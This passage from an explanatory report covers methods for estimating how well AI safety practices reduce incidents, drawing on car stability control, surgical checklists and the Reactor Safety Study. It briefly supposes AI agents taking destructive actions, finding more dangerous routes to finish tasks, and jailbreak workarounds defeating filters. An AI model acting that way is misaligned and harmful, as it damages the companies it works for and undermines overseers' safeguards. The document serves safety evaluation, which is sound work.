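Suppose a safeguard halves the number of incidents per task, and a company responds by giving its agents 30% more tasks of the same kind. The incident rate is still 50% lower, but the total number of incidents falls by only 35%. If the company instead gives the agents riskier tasks, or stops checking their work, the rate will fall by less than half. A laboratory test with fixed tasks can't measure these responses.

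### Choosing a group for an AI practice

These cases fall into three groups. Passive engineering measures, like stability control, work without anyone having to remember to use them. Human procedures, like the checklist, depend on attention and cooperation. Defences like phishing training are used against opponents who adapt by looking for attacks that still work.

| Practice | Early reduction | Reduction in wide use | Share kept |
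|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, cars | 35% | 38% | 108% |
| Stability control, light trucks and vans | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Checklist in Ontario, deaths | 47% | 8% | 18% |
| Checklist in Ontario, complications | 36% | 1% | 3% |

Suppose an engineering measure, such as removing an AI agent's permission to delete files, prevents 60% of destructive actions at the first companies to adopt it. The results for stability control suggest that it would still prevent at least 50% once widely used. But if the 60% comes from a laboratory test, the driving simulator is a closer comparison. Its 88% reduction fell to 38% for cars and 56% for light trucks and vans, which would lower the estimate for the AI measure to between 26% and 38%. This comparison is still loose because losing control in a simulator is a different outcome from a fatal crash.

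Requiring a person to approve each deletion is a human procedure, even though software enforces it. If it prevents 60% of destructive actions in tests, Ontario's result for deaths implies that it would prevent 11% in actual use, while Scotland's implies 47%. Software can make sure that a reviewer clicks a button, but that isn't enough to justify the higher figure, because Ontario's hospitals also reported nearly perfect compliance and a record of approval doesn't show that the reviewer read the request. An analyst should move towards Scotland's result only with evidence that reviewers will have the time and training to catch mistakes.

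Practices aimed at attackers are the hardest to estimate by analogy. The phishing trial used emails chosen beforehand, while a real attacker would drop the ones that failed, so its 9.5% may be too high for a determined opponent. For a filter against jailbreaks, an estimate that changes over time is more realistic than a single discount. Suppose the filter blocks 60% of attacks until a way around it spreads, then 10% until the developer repairs it, and is weakened for a quarter of the year. If attacks arrive evenly, it blocks 47.5% over the year. If attackers rush to use each weakness, so that half of all attacks come during those periods, it blocks 35%.

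The same filter may also prevent accidents, which need a different comparison. If half of the baseline incidents are accidents and half are attacks, and the filter prevents 50% of the accidents and 35% of the attacks, the overall reduction is 42.5%. The analyst should therefore divide incidents by cause before choosing a comparison group.

None of these industries changes as fast as AI. Kahane could compare the same car model up to three years before and after it received stability control, because the rest of the car changed little. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues wrote, it grows 512-fold in three years. An effect measured on today's agents may not apply to their successors, and the car data can't show how quickly it might fade. The analyst can allow for this by widening the estimate's range for later years and repeating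 the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

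## Combining the evidence and stating the uncertainty

An analyst who has tried several of these methods may have a test result, some comparison cases and a set of expert ranges, which will rarely give the same estimate. Because a single figure would hide these differences, the analyst can combine the evidence into a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible relative reduction is.

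### Turning a range into a curve

An expert's best guess and range don't say how likely the values in between are, so the analyst fits a curve to them. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. Its height at x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

A computer adjusts the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a and b, until the curve matches the expert's numbers. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a filter stops 40% of attacks, with a 90% range from 15% to 73%. A Beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 4 fits almost exactly. Its mean, a ÷ (a + b), is 43%, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 40% than below it.

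Quantities like the number of attacks have no natural ceiling. For these, the researchers use the PERT distribution, a stretched Beta that runs from a lowest to a highest value and peaks at the most likely one. Its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If a criminal group makes at least 5 attempts a year, most likely 20 and at most 95, the mean is 30.

Experts tend to report the most likely value, as Murray and colleagues note in their cyber study. The mean can be very different, so multiplying these best guesses gives misleading results. If a model multiplies four independent factors and each has a mean 1.5 times its most likely value, the mean result is about five times the product of the best guesses.

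A Beta distribution is a poor choice for the relative reduction because it rules out the possibility that the practice increases incidents. A safer choice is a log-normal distribution for the ratio of the new incident rate to the old. This is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so halving and doubling are equally far from no change. GovAI tried both distributions for the probabilities in its worm model, and the median expected damage typically differed by less than 20%. The choice matters more for a practice's effect, because only the log-normal distribution allows for harm.

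### Running the simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation combines these curves by drawing one value from each in every run. To estimate a practice's effect, each run should calculate the incident rate with and without the practice from the same draws. Suppose there are either 100 or 1,000 attackers, and the practice halves their success. If both rates use the same draw, the rate with the practice is always 0.5 times the rate without it. Separate draws could make that ratio 0.05, 0.5 or 5, even though the practice's effect is known.

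SaferAI's simulation also takes all the inputs in a run from one expert. Suppose expert A expects 10 attacks a year with a 10% chance of success, and expert B expects 40 with a 40% chance. A's answers imply one successful attack a year and B's imply 16, so the average is 8.5. If the simulation mixed their answers freely, half of the runs would pair one expert's number of attacks with the other's chance of success, a combination neither expert believes. Those runs would each produce four successful attacks a year, and the overall average would fall to 6.25.

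The spread in SaferAI's results comes entirely from the experts' uncertainty about the inputs. Each run gives the average annual harm for one set of inputs, not the harm in a particular year. A two-level simulation would add chance variation by drawing a set of inputs and then the events of a single year. Murray and colleagues left out chance variation to keep the model simple.

They also admit that their method probably understates total risk when damage has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events cause much of the harm. Their experts gave a best guess and a range for the average damage, but didn't estimate how damage varies from one attack to another. The researchers recommend modelling extreme events separately.

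Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $100,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average is about $600,000, six times the cost of an ordinary attack, and an expert who has seen only ordinary attacks could easily underestimate it. A practice that stops 60% of the ordinary attacks and none of the extreme ones would reduce incidents by 59% but harm by only 10%.

### A worked estimate

Suppose companies start giving each AI agent only the permissions its task requires. Software enforces the limits, but staff have to set them, so the practice is part engineering measure and part human procedure. An analyst wants to estimate the ratio of the new incident rate to the old at companies that use the practice, and has three kinds of evidence.

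| Evidence | Median ratio | 90% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison cases | 0.63 | 0.35–1.15 | 50% |
| Test result, discounted | 0.50 | 0.25–1.00 | 30% |
| Experts | 0.70 | 0.35–1.40 | 20% |
| Combined | 0.6 | 0.3–1.2 | |

The comparison cases are five results from safety measures in wide use. For stability control, the ratios were 0.62 for cars and 0.44 for light trucks and vans. For the surgical checklist, they were 0.63 in Scotland, 0.92 in Ontario and 1.0 across South Carolina, where researchers detected no effect. The median is 0.63. The analyst makes the interval wider than the spread of these results because AI agents differ from both cars and hospitals. The analyst gives these cases half the weight because their results are based on real harm in ordinary use.

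In a controlled test, the permission limits prevented 75% of destructive actions. The analyst expects two-thirds of that effect to carry over to ordinary use, a 50% reduction. The interval for the fraction of incidents remaining runs from 0.25, if the whole effect carries over, to 1, if none does. The test gets 30% of the weight in the combined estimate because it examined the actual practice, but the one-third discount is largely a guess.

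The experts expect a smaller benefit, and some think staff will stop checking the agents' work once the limits are in place. We give the experts' estimate 20% of the weight because forecasters have misjudged effects of this kind before, as in Active Site's laboratory trial.

Each run of the simulation picks one source, with a probability equal to its weight, and draws a ratio from that source's log-normal curve. The drawn ratios have a median of 0.6 and a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.2, so the best estimate is a 40% reduction in incidents, but anything from a 70% reduction to a 20% increase is plausible.

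The interval includes ratios above 1, which would mean more incidents, because the practice could backfire. Staff might become careless, or agents might find more dangerous ways to finish their tasks. The chance of an increase is about 11%, so a reduction is still about eight times as likely, and the interval doesn't show that the practice is ineffective.

The average ratio is about 0.66, which is higher than the median of 0.6 because the curve extends further above the median than below it. If ten incidents would occur without the practice, the expected number with it is 6.6. An insurer that covers many companies should use the average, because its total losses depend on it.

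The weights are judgements, but equal weights would give a combined median of 0.61, and no choice of weights could move it outside the range from 0.5 to 0.7. If the practice covered only 80% of use, and covered and uncovered use were otherwise equally risky, a ratio of 0.6 for covered use would become 0.68 overall.

A standard alternative is to treat the sources as independent measurements and weight each by its precision (1 divided by its variance). That gives nearly the same median but a narrower interval, from 0.42 to 0.89, which seems to rule out harm. The narrower interval isn't justified, because the sources share errors. The analyst chose the discount for the test with the same car and hospital studies in mind, and the experts had probably seen the test result.

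Weighting by precision also gives overconfident experts more influence. In SaferAI's cyber study, researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert, so a narrow range was often a poor sign that an expert agreed with the others, let alone that the expert was right.

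### Updating after rollout

Suppose the companies would have had ten incidents in the first year without the practice, and had four with it. The observed ratio is 0.4, but four is a small number, so the analyst combines this ratio with the earlier estimate instead of discarding that estimate.

On a logarithmic scale, this is a weighted average. An interval that extends by a factor of two on either side of the median corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.42, which gives the earlier estimate a precision of 5.6. The variance of the logarithm of a count is roughly 1 divided by the count, so four incidents have a precision of 4. The new median is then

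exp[(5.6 × ln 0.6 + 4 × ln 0.4) ÷ (5.6 + 4)] ≈ 0.51

The combined precision of 9.6 gives a 90% interval from about 0.30 to 0.86. The chance that the practice does harm has fallen from 11% to about 2%. A calculation that uses the exact count model instead of the logarithmic approximation gives a median of 0.49 and an interval from 0.29 to 0.80.

This assumes the analyst knows that ten incidents would have occurred, which is rarely true. If the expected number could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the median becomes 0.53 and the interval becomes 0.30 to 0.95. A better baseline would then improve the estimate, even though it provides no direct evidence about the practice.

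### When incidents are too rare to count

For rarer harms, a year without incidents may be only weak evidence that a practice works. If one incident was expected without the practice, the chance of seeing none is 37% if the practice does nothing and 61% if it halves the rate. An incident-free year is therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the practice halves the rate as if it does nothing. Such a year would move the median in the worked example from 0.60 to about 0.54.

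The "rule of three" gives the most that an incident-free record can show. If no incidents occur during some amount of exposure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

3 ÷ exposure

When three incidents are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Six million agent hours without an incident therefore give a 95% upper bound of three incidents per six million hours, or 0.5 per million. If the baseline was one per million, the practice has at least halved the rate at that confidence level, provided that incidents occur independently and someone would have noticed them.

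To demonstrate a 90% reduction in this way, the companies would need to see no incidents over enough exposure that 30 would be expected at the old rate. For a harm expected once in 20 years, they would need 60 incident-free years just to reject the possibility that the practice does nothing.

Near misses can supply more data. Suppose there are normally 20 near misses for every incident, and the companies record eight near misses in a year when they expected 20. If the practice reduces near misses and incidents by the same proportion, the worked estimate moves to 0.47, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.74. The near misses are more informative than the four incidents were, even though the companies expected only one incident that year.

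However, the proportions may differ, because a safeguard can turn incidents into near misses. If the number of near misses per incident could have changed by a factor of two either way, the interval widens to 0.30–0.90. Near misses are more useful if the analyst counts events that occur before the safeguard acts and separately checks how often the safeguard stops them.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

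A simulation includes only the uncertainty that someone has put into it, so running it more times won't reveal a route to harm that the model leaves out. GovAI addressed this by estimating worm damage in two ways. Its risk model multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage they would do. It also asked respondents directly about the overall risk, so that they could allow for anything the risk model left out.

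The two approaches produced broadly similar estimates, with AI able to write worm-grade attack code adding billions of dollars a year in expected damage. GovAI gave less weight to the direct estimates of baseline damage from all worms because it considered them implausibly high. They exceeded past damage from large worms, and GovAI argued that small worms were unlikely to account for the difference, since the largest attacks should cause most of the total. Giving a reason for weighting one estimate less is better than averaging the results automatically, although an analyst can also use such reasons to dismiss unwelcome answers.

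Estimates can agree on the total damage but disagree on how much of it a safeguard would prevent. GovAI's author, experts and superforecasters differed substantially over which attackers would cause the damage. Suppose a safeguard stops 80% of low-skilled attackers and nobody else. If low-skilled attackers cause 60% of the damage, the safeguard prevents 48% of it, but if they cause 20%, it prevents 16%. The analyst should therefore compare direct and modelled estimates of the reduction as well as of the total.

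If the two estimates differ and nobody can find a missing step or reaction, the analyst can keep both and give each a weight, as in the worked example. Adding detail to the model may not help. GovAI cites evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse, and warns that the modeller makes another choice with each extra parameter, which outsiders will struggle to check.

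### Which uncertainty is worth reducing

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the result depends on most. The simplest version changes one input at a time. In the earlier example of a safeguard with bypass and route switching, the reduction was 25%. Here are the results when each input varies over a plausible range:

| Input | Range | Resulting reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the protected step | 40–80% | 17–34% |
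| Incidents that bypass the step | 10–50% | 32–18% |
| Coverage | 60–90% | 19–28% |
| Prevented incidents that return by another route | 0–75% | 34–8% |

The last input matters most, so a study of what blocked attackers do next would be more useful than another laboratory test of the safeguard.

Sometimes no single input accounts for most of the uncertainty. In their nine cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues measured how much knowing any one factor exactly would change the distribution of total risk. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so no single study would have settled the result.

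Further information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the ten incidents a year in the worked example cost $100,000 each, and the practice costs $300,000 a year. Before rollout, the practice's expected saving is about $344,000 a year, which is $44,000 more than it costs. But it pays for itself only if the ratio is below 0.7, and there is a substantial chance that the ratio is higher. A study that revealed the exact ratio would let the company reject the practice in that case. For a one-year decision, such a study would be worth about $92,000. A real study would leave some uncertainty, so it would be worth less.

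If the practice cost only $50,000, perfect information would be worth about $34,000. The uncertainty would be the same, but the company would almost always adopt the practice anyway.

### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

Critics warn that numerical risk estimates appear more exact than they are. The best-known example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the decades of frustrating attempts to calculate accident probabilities that preceded it. The study used fault trees and event trees. The NRC's press release said a person living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

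A congressman's doubts led the NRC to commission a review of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the general method but couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure, however, that the error ranges were far too narrow. The data were thin, the study couldn't properly quantify failures with a common cause, and some of its statistics were wrong. Its calculations were also so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check them. On the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

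In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its chairman told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

Nuclear industry researchers disputed the direction of the study's error more than the width of its ranges. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the study had perhaps understated its error ranges, but not necessarily by much.

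The study's findings on relative risk proved more useful. The study found that small coolant leaks and human error were important sources of danger, and Lewis and colleagues criticised the NRC for not changing its priorities to match. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. The NRC now uses probabilistic risk assessment throughout its work, together with engineering judgement.

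Defenders of explicit numbers reply that the alternative is usually intuition, which can be just as wrong and is harder to examine. If one expert expects a "significant" reduction and another a "moderate" one, they may not know whether they disagree. With numbers, they can find the input on which they differ. Numerical predictions can also be tested. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, that is strong evidence against the model.

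The worked estimate would have allowed such a test. Before rollout, it implied an average of 3 to 12 incidents a year, compared with 10 without the practice. Allowing for chance variation gives a 90% range of 2 to 14 for the actual count, so 15 or more incidents would have been evidence against the estimate.

This defence has limits. A very wide range is almost impossible to prove wrong, and if AI systems improve during the test period, a failed prediction may have several explanations. The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports publishing numbers only when they come with honest ranges and calculations that others can follow. A fair summary of the worked estimate is "about a 40% reduction, but possibly anything from a 70% reduction to a 20% increase". Reporting it as "39.7%" would overstate its precision.

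### Bounds and cautious assumptions

When analysts have no good basis for any curve, Lewis and colleagues advised them to state the limits of their knowledge and quantify only upper and lower bounds. In the sensitivity example, the reduction is 3% with all four inputs at their worst values and 65% with all four at their best. The analyst would report these bounds without claiming which values between them are more likely.

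Bounds can still be enough to decide whether to adopt a practice. If incidents cost $1 million a year, the practice is worth adopting at a price below $30,000 and not worth adopting above $650,000. Between those prices, the bounds are too wide to decide. More elaborate methods can propagate intervals through a network of causes, but Murray and colleagues note that the calculations can become very demanding.

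Using a cautious value for every input makes the combined estimate much more cautious than any single input, although many analysts prefer to report one result calculated this way. If each of four independent inputs has a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as assumed, all four will be that bad only once in 10,000 cases. The 3% reduction is then an extreme case, and a company that treated it as realistic could reject a useful practice.

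Whether an estimate is cautious also depends on the decision it informs. A low estimate of a practice's effect is cautious when a regulator is deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release, but it could leave people unprotected when the regulator is deciding whether to require the practice. Mixing cautious and optimistic assumptions is worse, because nobody can then tell whether the result is likely to be too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues found this problem throughout the Reactor Safety Study.

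Using realistic inputs and adding the caution at the end is clearer. In the worked example, an analyst who wants to be 80% sure of not overstating the benefit would claim a 14% reduction before rollout, and about 34% once the first year's incidents are included. Anyone who wants more or less caution can read a different value from the same distribution.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five sectors, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements for unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs the same combination, but that developers don't yet understand their models' inner workings well enough to guarantee that the models would meet such requirements.

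### When a ranking is sounder

An analyst can sometimes tell which of two practices is better without knowing how well either works. Suppose practice A has a median ratio of 0.6 and practice B has one of 0.75, and each could be off by a factor of two, so their intervals overlap almost completely. If the errors are independent, the chance that A is better is only 65%. But if both estimates come from the same test and depend on the same guess about ordinary use, most of the error affects them equally. With a correlation of 0.95 between the errors, the chance that A is better rises to 95%, although neither reduction is any more certain.

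The NRC drew a similar distinction in 1979. In the instructions accompanying Hendrie's letter, it let staff use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs, as long as they considered the review's criticisms. Staff could also rank possible accidents by importance if the accidents were similar enough for the comparison to hold despite poor data. They could estimate the absolute probability that part of a plant would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.

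For AI, a ranking is most reliable when the practices work in similar ways, protect against the same incidents and have gone through the same tests, as with two filters against the same jailbreaks. Ranking a filter against an audit rule is less reliable because the filter's estimate would come mainly from tests and the audit rule's mainly from expert judgement, so their errors would be unlikely to cancel.
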